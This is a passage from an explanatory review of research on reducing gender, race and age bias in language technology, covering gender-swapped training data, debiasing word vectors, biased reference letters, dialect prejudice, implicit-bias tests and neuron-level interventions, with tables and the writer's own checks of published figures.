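| Coreference model from 2017, named people left alone | 3.00 | 1.03 | 67.20 | 67.40 |
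| Coreference model from 2016, named people left alone | 2.95 | 0.93 | 69.10 | 69.02 |
| Language model, named people left alone | 0.054 | 0.029 | 83.39 | 84.03 |
| Language model, all gendered words swapped | 0.054 | 0.008 | 83.39 | 83.63 |

Bias fell by about two thirds in the coreference models, with almost no effect on performance. The language model started with little of this bias. An occupation was typically about 5.5% more likely after one pronoun than after the other, a difference of 0.054 in log-probability. Swapping every gendered word cut this gap to under 1%. Leaving the words that referred to named people unchanged cut it only to about 3%, probably because the text kept many of its original pronouns.

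The test favours the method because the test sentences differ by the same kind of swap that the training data contained. Lu and colleagues expected full swapping to neutralise the bias they measured. The result shows that "he" and "she" had less influence on the choice of occupation, but not whether associations involving other words changed.

The team also found that bias grew during training as the models got better at their tasks, presumably because stereotypes in a text help predict that text. Swapping gendered words greatly limited this growth.

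### Swapping names as well

Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that referred to named people, to avoid turning "Queen Elizabeth" into a king. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out that if a text calls Tom a successful executive and then uses "he", the sentence goes into the training data twice, unchanged, and strengthens the link between "he" and "executive".

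To solve this, they also swapped first names. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired each man's name with a woman's name that was similarly frequent and indicated gender about as strongly. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have. Matching on gender alone could pair James with the much rarer Sybil, which would then appear mostly in contexts typical of men and take on James's association with them. A separate program distinguished names like Rose and Mark from the ordinary words.

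They also tried replacing text instead of adding copies, which avoids doubling the training data. Each document had a 50% chance of having its gendered words swapped, so if each of the ten nurse sentences were its own document, on average five would have "she" and five would have "he".

The team trained word vectors on news articles and on Wikipedia, then tested whether maths and science words were closer to masculine words, and arts words closer to feminine ones. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, where 0 means no bias. Both methods in the table add altered copies of the text to the training data.

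| Text and comparison | Unedited | Named people left alone | Names swapped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, maths and arts | 1.32 | 1.16 | −0.49 |
| News, science and arts | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia, maths and arts | 1.64 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Wikipedia, science and arts | 1.51 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

Exempting named people from the swaps made little difference. Swapping their names removed most of the measured bias in the news text, but much less in Wikipedia, where the science comparison didn't improve at all. Replacing text instead of adding copies lowered the Wikipedia science figure only to 1.37. Swapping names also made no clear difference on Wikipedia to a third comparison, between careers and family, which should have benefited most because it uses first names to represent gender. Stereotyped words did become less similar to one another after names were swapped, though much of that similarity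 remained.

Vectors trained on the swapped text kept the gender information needed to solve analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". Vectors trained on the unedited news text got 9.3% of these analogies wrong, and swapping reduced that error rate. A rival method, which removes a "gender direction" from the finished vectors, raised it to at least 27.1%.

The word lists these methods use are a weak point. Lu's list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which Hall Maudslay and colleagues consider counterproductive because it treats "manager" as masculine. Words like "uterus" have no counterpart to swap with, and a list of pairs leaves out non-binary people.

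### Keeping the swapped sentences grammatical

In Spanish, swapping only the noun in "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) gives "el ingeniera experto", with a masculine article and adjective around a feminine noun. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that changes the other words as well:

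1. It analyses the sentence, recording each word's dictionary form, its gender and number, and its grammatical link to other words.
2. It changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person.
3. A statistical model works out which other words must now change gender.
4. Another program produces the new forms, here "la ingeniera experta".

The third step missed about a quarter of the necessary changes in Spanish and 38% in Hebrew. For example, in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it may change "ingeniero" to the feminine "ingeniera" but leave "escritor" masculine, because it doesn't account for both nouns referring to the same person.

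The team then trained small language models on a million Wikipedia sentences per language, with and without the swapped copies. The table shows the log-probabilities that the Spanish models gave to three phrases meaning "the good engineer". A number closer to zero means a more probable phrase.

| Phrase | Original text | Gendered words swapped naively | Whole sentence adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
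| El ingeniero bueno (masculine) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena (feminine) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |
| Masculine minus feminine | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

If the paper's log-probabilities use natural logarithms, the original model assigned the masculine phrase about 40 times the probability of the feminine one, and the model trained on properly adjusted sentences assigned it about seven times. Naive swapping left the gap unchanged and taught the model bad grammar, making the ungrammatical phrase the most likely of the three. The paper lists the gap after naive swapping as 6.2, but its log-probabilities give 3.8.

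Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, the full method reduced the gap between masculine and feminine phrases by a factor of 2.5 on average. The factor was 5.0 for Spanish but only 1.2 for Italian, so the average is a weak predictor of the result in a new language.

### A learned rewriter for gender, race and age

*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few sources of evidence on biases other than gender. The team had crowdworkers rewrite 98,583 short texts to change the gender, race or age of a chosen person or group. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, roughly 15% changed race and roughly 15% changed age. The team then trained a neural network on these examples. It takes a text, a word in it and a new attribute, and rewrites everything that depends on that word.

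A learned rewriter can handle cases that word lists miss. When changing the woman in "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek" to a man, the network correctly wrote "his friends cheek", while one rule-based tool wrote "him friends cheek" and another changed nothing. When it changed an eleven-year-old to an adult, it also changed "most boys my age" to "most men my age". It still made small grammatical mistakes, such as "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'". It also introduces factual errors, such as changing Queen Victoria to a King Victor. Qian and colleagues accept such errors in training data for general language models, but warn against using the method for tasks such as detecting misinformation.

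They used the rewriter on the training text of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. The rewrites replaced the originals, so both models had the same amount of text. The experiment used a smaller text collection (16 GB) and a larger one (160 GB):

| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
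| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| Word and sentence association tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

The HolisticBias score is the percentage of comparisons between descriptions of people in which the model's probabilities differ significantly. The association-test score is the percentage of tests that find a significant bias. Lower is better for both. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely, so 50% is ideal.

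The gender results all improved, though on the larger collection the HolisticBias score fell by only five points. The race results are less clear. With 160 GB of text, one test improved slightly and another got worse. The age results got worse in two of four comparisons. Qian and colleagues suggest this is because people express age in many ways, including phrases like "I was born 25 years ago" that contain no obvious word to change. Both models had about the same average accuracy on six standard language tasks.

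Pretraining on rewritten text takes a lot of computing power. The FairBERTa team used 256 graphics processors, and current models train on far more text. The team therefore also tried rewriting only the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that prepares a pretrained model for a task. They measured how often a model changed its answer when the rewriter altered references to people in a question. Rewriting the fine-tuning data lowered this rate from 4.66% to 3.23% for RoBERTa trained on 160 GB of text. FairBERTa, which was pretrained on rewritten text, reached 3.19% with the same fine-tuning, so rewriting the pretraining data added almost nothing at this size. However, the measure uses the same rewriter that produced the training data, which probably makes both models look less biased than they are.

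### Tuning a translator on 388 sentences

Swapping gendered words in translation training data is harder because the changes must match in both languages. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, instead wrote a small gender-balanced dataset. They put 194 occupations into the sentence "The [occupation] finished his work", did the same with "her", and provided correct translations. This gave 388 sentences, enough to tune an already trained translation system in minutes.

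For comparison, they tuned the same translation models on sentences from the original training data, with and without gender-swapped copies. The table shows accuracy on WinoMT, which tests gender in translated occupations, and the BLEU score on ordinary text, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Version | German: accuracy | German: BLEU | Spanish: accuracy | Spanish: BLEU | Hebrew: accuracy | Hebrew: BLEU |
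|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original translator | 60.1% | 42.7 | 49.6% | 27.8 | 51.3% | 23.8 |
| Tuned on unswapped sentences | 60.7% | 41.8 | 53.0% | 28.3 | 53.6% | 23.5 |
| Tuned on those plus swapped copies | 64.0% | 42.5 | 52.8% | 27.7 | 48.3% | 23.8 |
| Tuned on 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% | 40.8 | 68.6% | 26.7 | 65.7% | 22.9 |
| Tuned on 388 sentences for longer | 85.3% | 36.5 | 72.4% | 25.3 | 72.6% | 22.5 |
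| Tuned on 388 sentences, with a penalty | 74.2% | 42.2 | 67.8% | 27.2 | 65.2% | 23.3 |
| Original translation, rewritten | 81.7% | 42.5 | 68.4% | 27.7 | 63.8% | 23.6 |

Tuning on gender-swapped copies helped a little in German. In Spanish it did no better than tuning on the unswapped sentences, and in Hebrew it did worse than no tuning. One likely reason is that the original translator produced the translations of the swapped English sentences. It could still translate "the doctor" with its usual masculine noun when the sentence said "she", and the tuned model would then learn the same mistake.

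The 388 sentences worked much better, but translation quality suffered. With longer tuning, German BLEU fell by more than six points, because the model partly forgot how to translate anything else. Saunders and Byrne tried two ways to prevent this. The first adds a penalty to the training loss L:

L′ = L + λ Σ F_j (θ_j − θ_j^B)²

Here θ_j is a model parameter, θ_j^B is its value before tuning, and F_j estimates the parameter's importance for ordinary translation. Tuning can change unimportant parameters freely but incurs a penalty for changing important ones, and λ sets the size of that penalty. This limited the drop in translation quality to about half a BLEU point, but the gain in accuracy was somewhat smaller.

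The other solution is a local rewrite. The original system translates the sentence, a program lists the masculine and feminine forms of each word in the translation, and the tuned model picks the best combination. The rest of the wording can't change, so BLEU stays within 0.2 points of the original. The rewrite also works on systems the researchers can't retrain. It raised accuracy on Google Translate's 2019 output from 59.4% to 80.0% in German, from 53.1% to 68.9% in Spanish and from 53.7% to 64.6% in Hebrew.

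The team replaced every WinoMT occupation in the 388 sentences with phrases like "the tall woman". Accuracy still rose to 71.2% in German, though only to 56.5% in Hebrew, so the models hadn't simply memorised the occupations.

The tuning reduced the masculine default more than it reduced stereotyping. In Hebrew, tuning with early stopping changed the gap between masculine and feminine cases from 15.1 points in favour of men to 3.3 in favour of women. The gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical cases only fell from 26.4 to 20.2. A balanced set teaches a model that feminine forms are as common as masculine ones, but each of these sentences mentions only one person, so they don't train it to work out whether "she" refers to the doctor or the nurse.

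### Removing names and pronouns from biographies

Developers can also delete gendered words instead of swapping them. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues tested this in *Bias in Bios* (2019), using 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which states the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. The three kinds of classifier ranged from a simple one that uses only which words occur to a neural network. They trained each kind both with and without first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Ms" in the text.

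With all words available, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons, so their share of the surgeons it recognised was:

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

A recruiter who used this classifier to search for surgeons would see an even smaller share of women than the profession has. Across occupations, the fewer women there were, the worse the classifiers did at recognising them, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86.

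Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But large gaps remained for some occupations, and the correlations only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74.

To measure the remaining gender information, the researchers trained other classifiers to predict gender from the edited biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and the classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The neural network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". For example, a surgeon's biography might mention her husband or an award for women in medicine. The occupation classifier also gave the word "women" more weight after names and pronouns were removed, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for them.

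Deleting those five words wouldn't solve the problem, because many other words are slightly more common in biographies of one gender. Some of these words may reflect real differences in specialism that a recruiter would want to know about. The weights are also imperfect evidence of what causes the gaps, since the network put weight on "women" even for occupations with little or no gap.

Deletion also left associations in the network's pretrained word vectors, which came from other, unedited text. When tested on biographies containing "she", the network trained without pronouns gave the word more attention than the network trained with pronouns did. A developer who edits only the text used in the last stage of training can therefore leave earlier associations in place.

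Swapping may work better than deleting for a classifier, because each swapped copy keeps the same correct answer and so trains the classifier to ignore the gendered word. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) added pronoun-swapped copies to a classifier's training data, and the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 7.2 to 0.7 percentage points. With variants written by a language model, the gap was 1.9 points. The accuracy figures look slightly off, though. With pronoun-swapped copies, accuracy was 96.3% for men and 95.6% for women, but overall accuracy was also 95.6%, which would be possible only if nearly all the test cases were women.

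Neither result is much evidence about current large language models, which are trained on far more text and in several stages. Researchers are still working on the method, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), but the large experiments on swapping date from 2018 to 2022.

### Fine-tuning on gender-fair text

Swapping produces more sentences with "he" and "she", while gender-fair rewriting replaces gendered words with neutral ones like "they" and "firefighter". A model trained on text rewritten this way might start to write "firefighter", or it might stop associating the job with men. It could easily do the first without the second and write "The firefighter took off his helmet".

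Bartl and Leavy (2024), in *From Showgirls to Performers*, looked for the second effect in English. They searched web text for nouns with gendered parts such as "-man" and "girl-". "Businessman" occurred 3,830 times and "businesswoman" 231 times. They wrote neutral alternatives, such as "hunter" for "huntsman" and "crush" for "man-crush", which gave 692 pairs including plurals, compared with 91 in the NeuTral Rewriter's list.

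The researchers made these replacements in text from news sites, other web pages and Wikipedia, and kept only the lines that changed, about 514,000 words and punctuation marks. In a second version, the NeuTral Rewriter also changed "he" and "she" to "they", so "He told newsmen" became "They told reporters". They fine-tuned three small models, GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and Phi-1.5, on each version.

Bartl and Leavy report an overall reduction in stereotyping across the models and less harmful language in gendered contexts. This supports the idea that neutral rewriting can help remove bias from training data, an idea Vanmassenhove and colleagues had left untested. But both versions of the training text contained the new nouns, so some of the change could come from the extra training. In Saunders and Byrne's Spanish test, unedited sentences helped as much as swapped ones.

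Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, looked for the first effect in Polish, where masculine generics are the norm. People rewrote texts such as laws and news reports in gender-fair language, mostly by naming both genders, as in "prawnik" and "prawniczka" (a male and a female lawyer). The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 23,532 examples, each with a request, an original passage and its rewrite. The models had to change masculine generics but leave alone masculine words that don't refer to a person, such as "komitet" (committee).

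On a 100-point scale, fine-tuning raised the F1 score of the best model, the Polish Bielik-11B, from 0.52 to 68.68. About 73% of the changes it made matched the reference, and it made about 65% of the changes it should have made. Detailed instructions without fine-tuning raised the score only to about 3. Accuracy on a Polish general-knowledge test fell slightly, from 56.56% to 55.74%.

Translation from English into gender-fair Polish went less well. On Wróblewska and Żuk's human-written test, Bielik's BLEU score fell from 41.5 to 34.3 after tuning, even with the larger of their two training sets, though they conclude that the tuning doesn't harm translation. BLEU penalises acceptable translations that differ from the reference, which may explain part of the drop, but the references were gender-fair too.

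The Polish tests measure whether a model uses the right forms, not whether it has lost any stereotypes. A model could score well by adding "prawniczka" wherever "prawnik" appears and still write stories in which the lawyer is a man and the secretary a woman. Researchers would have to test the model's associations before and after the tuning to find out whether its stereotypes had changed. The training also covered only masculine, feminine and neutral wording, because Polish has no standard non-binary forms yet.

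## Biased associations that remain when the words have changed

A rewriter changes a model's wording but not its associations, which can also affect the content of its answers. For example, a chatbot asked to suggest a career for someone's niece might suggest nursing because she is a girl. A rewriter can change "She would make a good nurse" to "They would make a good nurse", but the suggestion is still nursing. If the chatbot suggests engineering for a nephew with the same interests, the two children get different advice even though both answers use gender-neutral language.

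How much this matters depends on whether associations affect the traits, advice and decisions that a rewriter doesn't change. A model could have a measurable association that has little influence on what it writes.

### Removing the gender direction from word vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether bias in word vectors can remain after its most visible sign is gone. Word vectors are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts.

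Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a direction that separates masculine words from feminine ones. Call this direction g, scaled to length 1. For a word vector w, also of length 1, the dot product w · g (multiply the matching numbers and add the results) measures how the word leans. A positive value means that it leans masculine, and a negative value that it leans feminine. A method from 2016, by Bolukbasi and colleagues, removes this lean from every word that isn't gendered by definition:

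w′ = w − (w · g) g

The method then scales the new vector back to length 1, as Bansal (2022) explains in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*. In an invented example with three numbers per vector (real vectors have hundreds), g is (1, 0, 0), so the first number is the gender lean. For "nurse", w · g is −0.6, and subtracting −0.6 × (1, 0, 0) sets the first number to zero.

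| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Receptionist | (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Engineer | (0.6, −0.48, 0.64) | (0, −0.6, 0.8) |
| Similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of "nurse" and "engineer" | −0.74 | −0.60 |

The similarity is the dot product of the two vectors, with a maximum of 1. After the correction, none of the three words leans toward either gender. But "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", because the other two numbers also differ between these jobs. A program that has learned to treat receptionists as women could easily treat nurses the same way.

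Gonen and Goldberg looked for this pattern in real vectors. Besides the 2016 method, they tested one that trains new vectors so that most gender information collects in the last number, which users can then drop. They used each word's lean before the correction to label it masculine or feminine, and ran several tests:

| Test | Direction removed: before | Direction removed: after | New training: before | New training: after |
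|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting the gender label of 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between an occupation's original lean and its number of masculine neighbours | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

In the first test, a program divided the 500 most masculine and 500 most feminine words into two groups by similarity alone. In the second, a classifier learned from 1,000 labelled words and predicted the labels of others. Guessing would be about 50% accurate in both tests. The third test counted how many of the words closest to each occupation had originally leaned masculine. Men's names remained closer to words for careers, maths and science, and women's names to words for family and the arts.

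The first two tests used the words with the strongest original gender bias, so they are weaker evidence about the average word. But Gonen and Goldberg's main objection holds: the gender direction is a way to measure bias, and setting that measure to zero leaves much of the bias in place. They warn that a résumé-screening program could still learn to favour men from the remaining cues.

These experiments edited vectors, while a rewriter edits text. Their percentages also don't apply to current language models, which compute a new vector for a word in each context. But pronouns are like the gender direction in that both are only the easiest sign of gender to measure. A rewriter can remove every gendered pronoun and leave surrounding words that still differ for men and women. In *Bias in Bios*, for example, classifiers could often predict a person's gender after the researchers had deleted names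 and pronouns.

### Reference letters

Letters of recommendation show what bias a pronoun rewriter would leave behind. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT and Alpaca, a smaller open model, write letters from short Wikipedia biographies, varying the person's name and gender. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca 4,228.

In letters based on the same biography, ChatGPT wrote that a woman "takes pride in her work" and collaborates well, and that a man was "a true original, unafraid to speak his mind". A rewriter would change these phrases to "takes pride in their work" and "unafraid to speak their mind". The employer could no longer tell from the pronouns which candidate was a woman, but her letter would still be less impressive.

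Wan and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they also measured the whole set. One classifier counted formal sentences, another positive ones, and a third "agentic" ones, which describe someone as assertive or as a leader. For each measure, the team compared the average percentage in men's letters (m) with that in women's letters (f):

t = (mean_m − mean_f) / √(s_m² / n_m + s_f² / n_f)

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of letters. For agentic sentences, t was 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Men's letters were also more positive and more formal, though for each model one of these two differences was weak.

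A small difference can produce a high t, because t grows with the number of letters. If about half the letters were for each gender, the gap in agentic language was roughly 0.27 standard deviations for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca, so many women got more agentic letters than many men did. Even a small average disadvantage could matter when employers compare similar candidates. The scores for agentic language may also reflect some of ChatGPT's stereotypes, because the team trained the classifier on text that ChatGPT had written.

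Some of the difference came from things the models made up, and a local rewrite would keep the invented praise. The team used another program to find sentences that the biography didn't support. In ChatGPT's letters, the invented sentences about men were more positive than the men's letters as a whole, and those about women were less agentic than the women's letters as a whole.

In a separate test, ChatGPT wrote 120 letters from little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. The team compared the odds of certain kinds of words appearing in letters for men and letters for women. An odds ratio above 1 means the words were more common in letters for men. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.07 for leadership words, 0.91 for words about warmth and helpfulness, and 0.84 for words about personal life.

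Both models are now old, and newer ones may write fairer letters. For this task, rewriting the prompt would probably work better than rewriting the letter. If the biography contained no name or gendered word, the model would be less likely to write a different letter for a woman. But other details could still reveal her gender, and in the French and German tests of prompts, models often used masculine words even when the prompt had none.

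### Dialect as a hidden cue

Language models can respond strongly to dialect, a cue to race that no list of sensitive words would contain. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge the writers of short texts in African American English and in standard American English. The texts in one pair had the same meaning, but one began "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race.

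The team tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using 2,019 such pairs and a set of unpaired tweets. They compared the probabilities each model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" after each text. They also asked the models directly about African Americans. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives they linked most strongly to the dialect were all negative.

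The dialect also affected decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were guilty of first-degree murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of the African American English speakers to death and 22.8% of the standard English speakers. These results show that the association can influence a choice, but they don't predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case this way.

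Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, mainly changed how models answered when asked directly about African Americans. The team compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named African Americans. When the prompt gave only the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two models may also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of dialects. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training can even increase implicit bias by making models less aware of race.

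A rewriter that removed every mention of race would have left these prompts unchanged. Translating the text into standard English before the model reads it would remove the dialect cue, but it would also change the defendant's or job applicant's own words. The experiment doesn't show that models respond to equally subtle cues about gender.

### Models that pass explicit tests

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for their opinion, from implicit bias, which shows up only in indirect tests. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this distinction to language models. GPT-4 did well on the explicit tests. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 gave that as its answer 98% of the time.

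The team then gave eight models an indirect test. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names or labels after each. The score for a test with "Julia" and "Ben" is:

bias = (family words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (career words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

A score of 1 means the model follows the stereotype completely, 0 means it shows no preference, and −1 means it does the opposite. In one version with school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" to five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

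On average, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The bias was strongest for race, followed by gender. All eight models associated science with boys.

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a wedding workshop and which should lead a management workshop. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one. A rewriter couldn't correct this, because "Julia should lead the wedding workshop" contains no pronoun or gendered job title, and replacing the names would make the answer useless.

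The decisions were less biased than the word lists, and the bias shrank further when the team asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 was nearly as willing to approve of female students studying science as humanities. Its bias appeared mainly when it had to choose between a man and a woman, so an audit that tests each answer separately could miss it.

Later studies have found similar gaps. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports little explicit stereotyping but significant implicit stereotyping in every model it tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a 2026 study of medical decisions, used Bai's word test 12,000 times and found an average score of 0.38 overall and 0.40 for gender. Across all categories, GPT-4o scored 0.45 and the very small Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22, so a more capable model isn't necessarily less biased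 on this test.

Reasoning before answering makes a large difference in some models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test for 15 of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning:

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
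| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the clearest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The link between gender and careers was among those that weakened most.

Apsel and Jones also tested associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause", a neutral word, and words like "damage" that often appear near it. Reasoning didn't weaken these associations. This may be because the models had learned to avoid social stereotypes and did so while reasoning. They might have started with the stereotyped answer and then suppressed it, which would make reasoning a little like a rewriter inside the model. Apsel and Jones caution that a lower score may not mean less bias in other tasks.

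### Whether association scores predict behaviour

The strongest reason to doubt the importance of hidden associations is that scores for them often fail to predict what a system does. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied the most common score for word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It starts with how much closer a word w is to one set of words, A, than to another, B:

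s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to A − average similarity of w to B

If A contains men's names and B contains women's, a positive value for "engineer" means the word is closer to the men's names. The full test compares these values for two groups of words, such as career words and family words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with errors in finished applications across several tasks and languages, checking, for example, whether a system recognised correct cases equally often for both groups. Higher WEAT scores correlated with more application bias only in very restricted settings. Often there was no correlation, or a negative one. The researchers advise developers to test the application itself.

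This objection weakens both claims that rewrites reduce bias and claims that they don't. If a high score doesn't show that a system will treat women unfairly, a lower score after gender-swapped training doesn't show that it will treat them better. The objection also means that the word groups in Gonen and Goldberg's tests might do little harm in practice.

Part of the problem was that the two measurements covered different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference, but there was still little or none for hate speech detection. The coreference system was still biased when its word vectors had a WEAT score of zero, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1 score.

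Matching the measurements too closely can create the opposite problem. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an association score that had correlated strongly with bias in an application when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the score was calculated on a different dataset. The earlier score had captured something about the original dataset, and apparently much less about the model in general.

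Bai and colleagues designed their word and decision tests to match, and found a clear link between the two in GPT-4. Each one-point increase in the word score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the model would make the stereotyped choice about 73% of the time at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list may have influenced its decision and made the two more consistent than they would be in separate conversations. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions mirrored the word test, which makes them less like real tasks.

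Researchers still disagree about whether association scores predict a model's decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) is sceptical, as its title shows, and its review of earlier work notes that an association score can change without changing an application's behaviour. Association scores therefore seem useful for deciding what to investigate, but not for certifying that a model is fair. The work on letters and the dialect experiment provide stronger evidence on this point because they measured descriptions and choices directly.

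### Switching off gender neurons

Researchers have also tried to intervene inside the model. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (May 2026), You, Nikeghbal and Diesner looked for neurons linked to feminine, masculine and neutral wording. A neuron is a small unit that produces a number as the model processes each piece of text.

They ran thousands of sentences of each kind through two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and recorded how active each neuron was. One of their criteria was the difference between a neuron's average activity for one kind of sentence (μ_g) and for the other two (μ_o), relative to its usual variation (σ):

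d = (μ_g − μ_o) / √((σ_g² + σ_o²) / 2)

To count as feminine, for example, a neuron had to have a d of at least 0.5 and meet criteria for how often it was active. Many of the selected neurons were in the models' earliest layers.

The researchers then asked each model to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form. They did this once normally and once with the neurons for the other two forms switched off. The table shows how switching them off changed the share of gendered and neutral terms in the output, in percentage points, on the larger of two test sets:

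| Model and requested form | Masculine terms | Feminine terms | Neutral terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, feminine | −0.04 | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, masculine | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Qwen, neutral | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Llama, feminine | −0.33 | +0.89 | −0.04 |
| Llama, masculine | +0.33 | −0.65 | −0.10 |
| Llama, neutral | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |

Most of the changes are in the intended direction, but tiny. An increase of 0.22 points is about one extra neutral term in every 450 words. Llama used neutral terms less often, even though it was prompted to use them. On the smaller test set, the share of neutral terms hardly changed in either model.

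An older way of choosing neurons raised the share of neutral terms in Qwen by 5.81 points, while masculine terms fell by 0.16 and feminine terms rose by 0.06. You et al. consider this less precise because of the small rise in feminine terms. It could be the better result for someone who wants neutral text, unless the model was just repeating neutral words.

Two people also judged 200 outputs from each condition. The shares in which they found the requested gender rose from 85.4% and 86.9% without the intervention to 99.0% and 94.4% with it. This is a much larger improvement than in the word counts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It is unclear how the intervention affected meaning. In one judge's ratings, the share of outputs that kept the original idea rose from 98.0% to 100%, while in the other's it fell from 93.4% to 85.9%.

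Switching off neurons is a deeper intervention than a local rewrite, but these tests, like the Polish tests of gender-fair wording, checked only whether the right words appeared. Researchers could test whether it weakens stereotypes by repeating the reference-letter experiment with the neurons switched off and checking whether the letters for women become more agentic.

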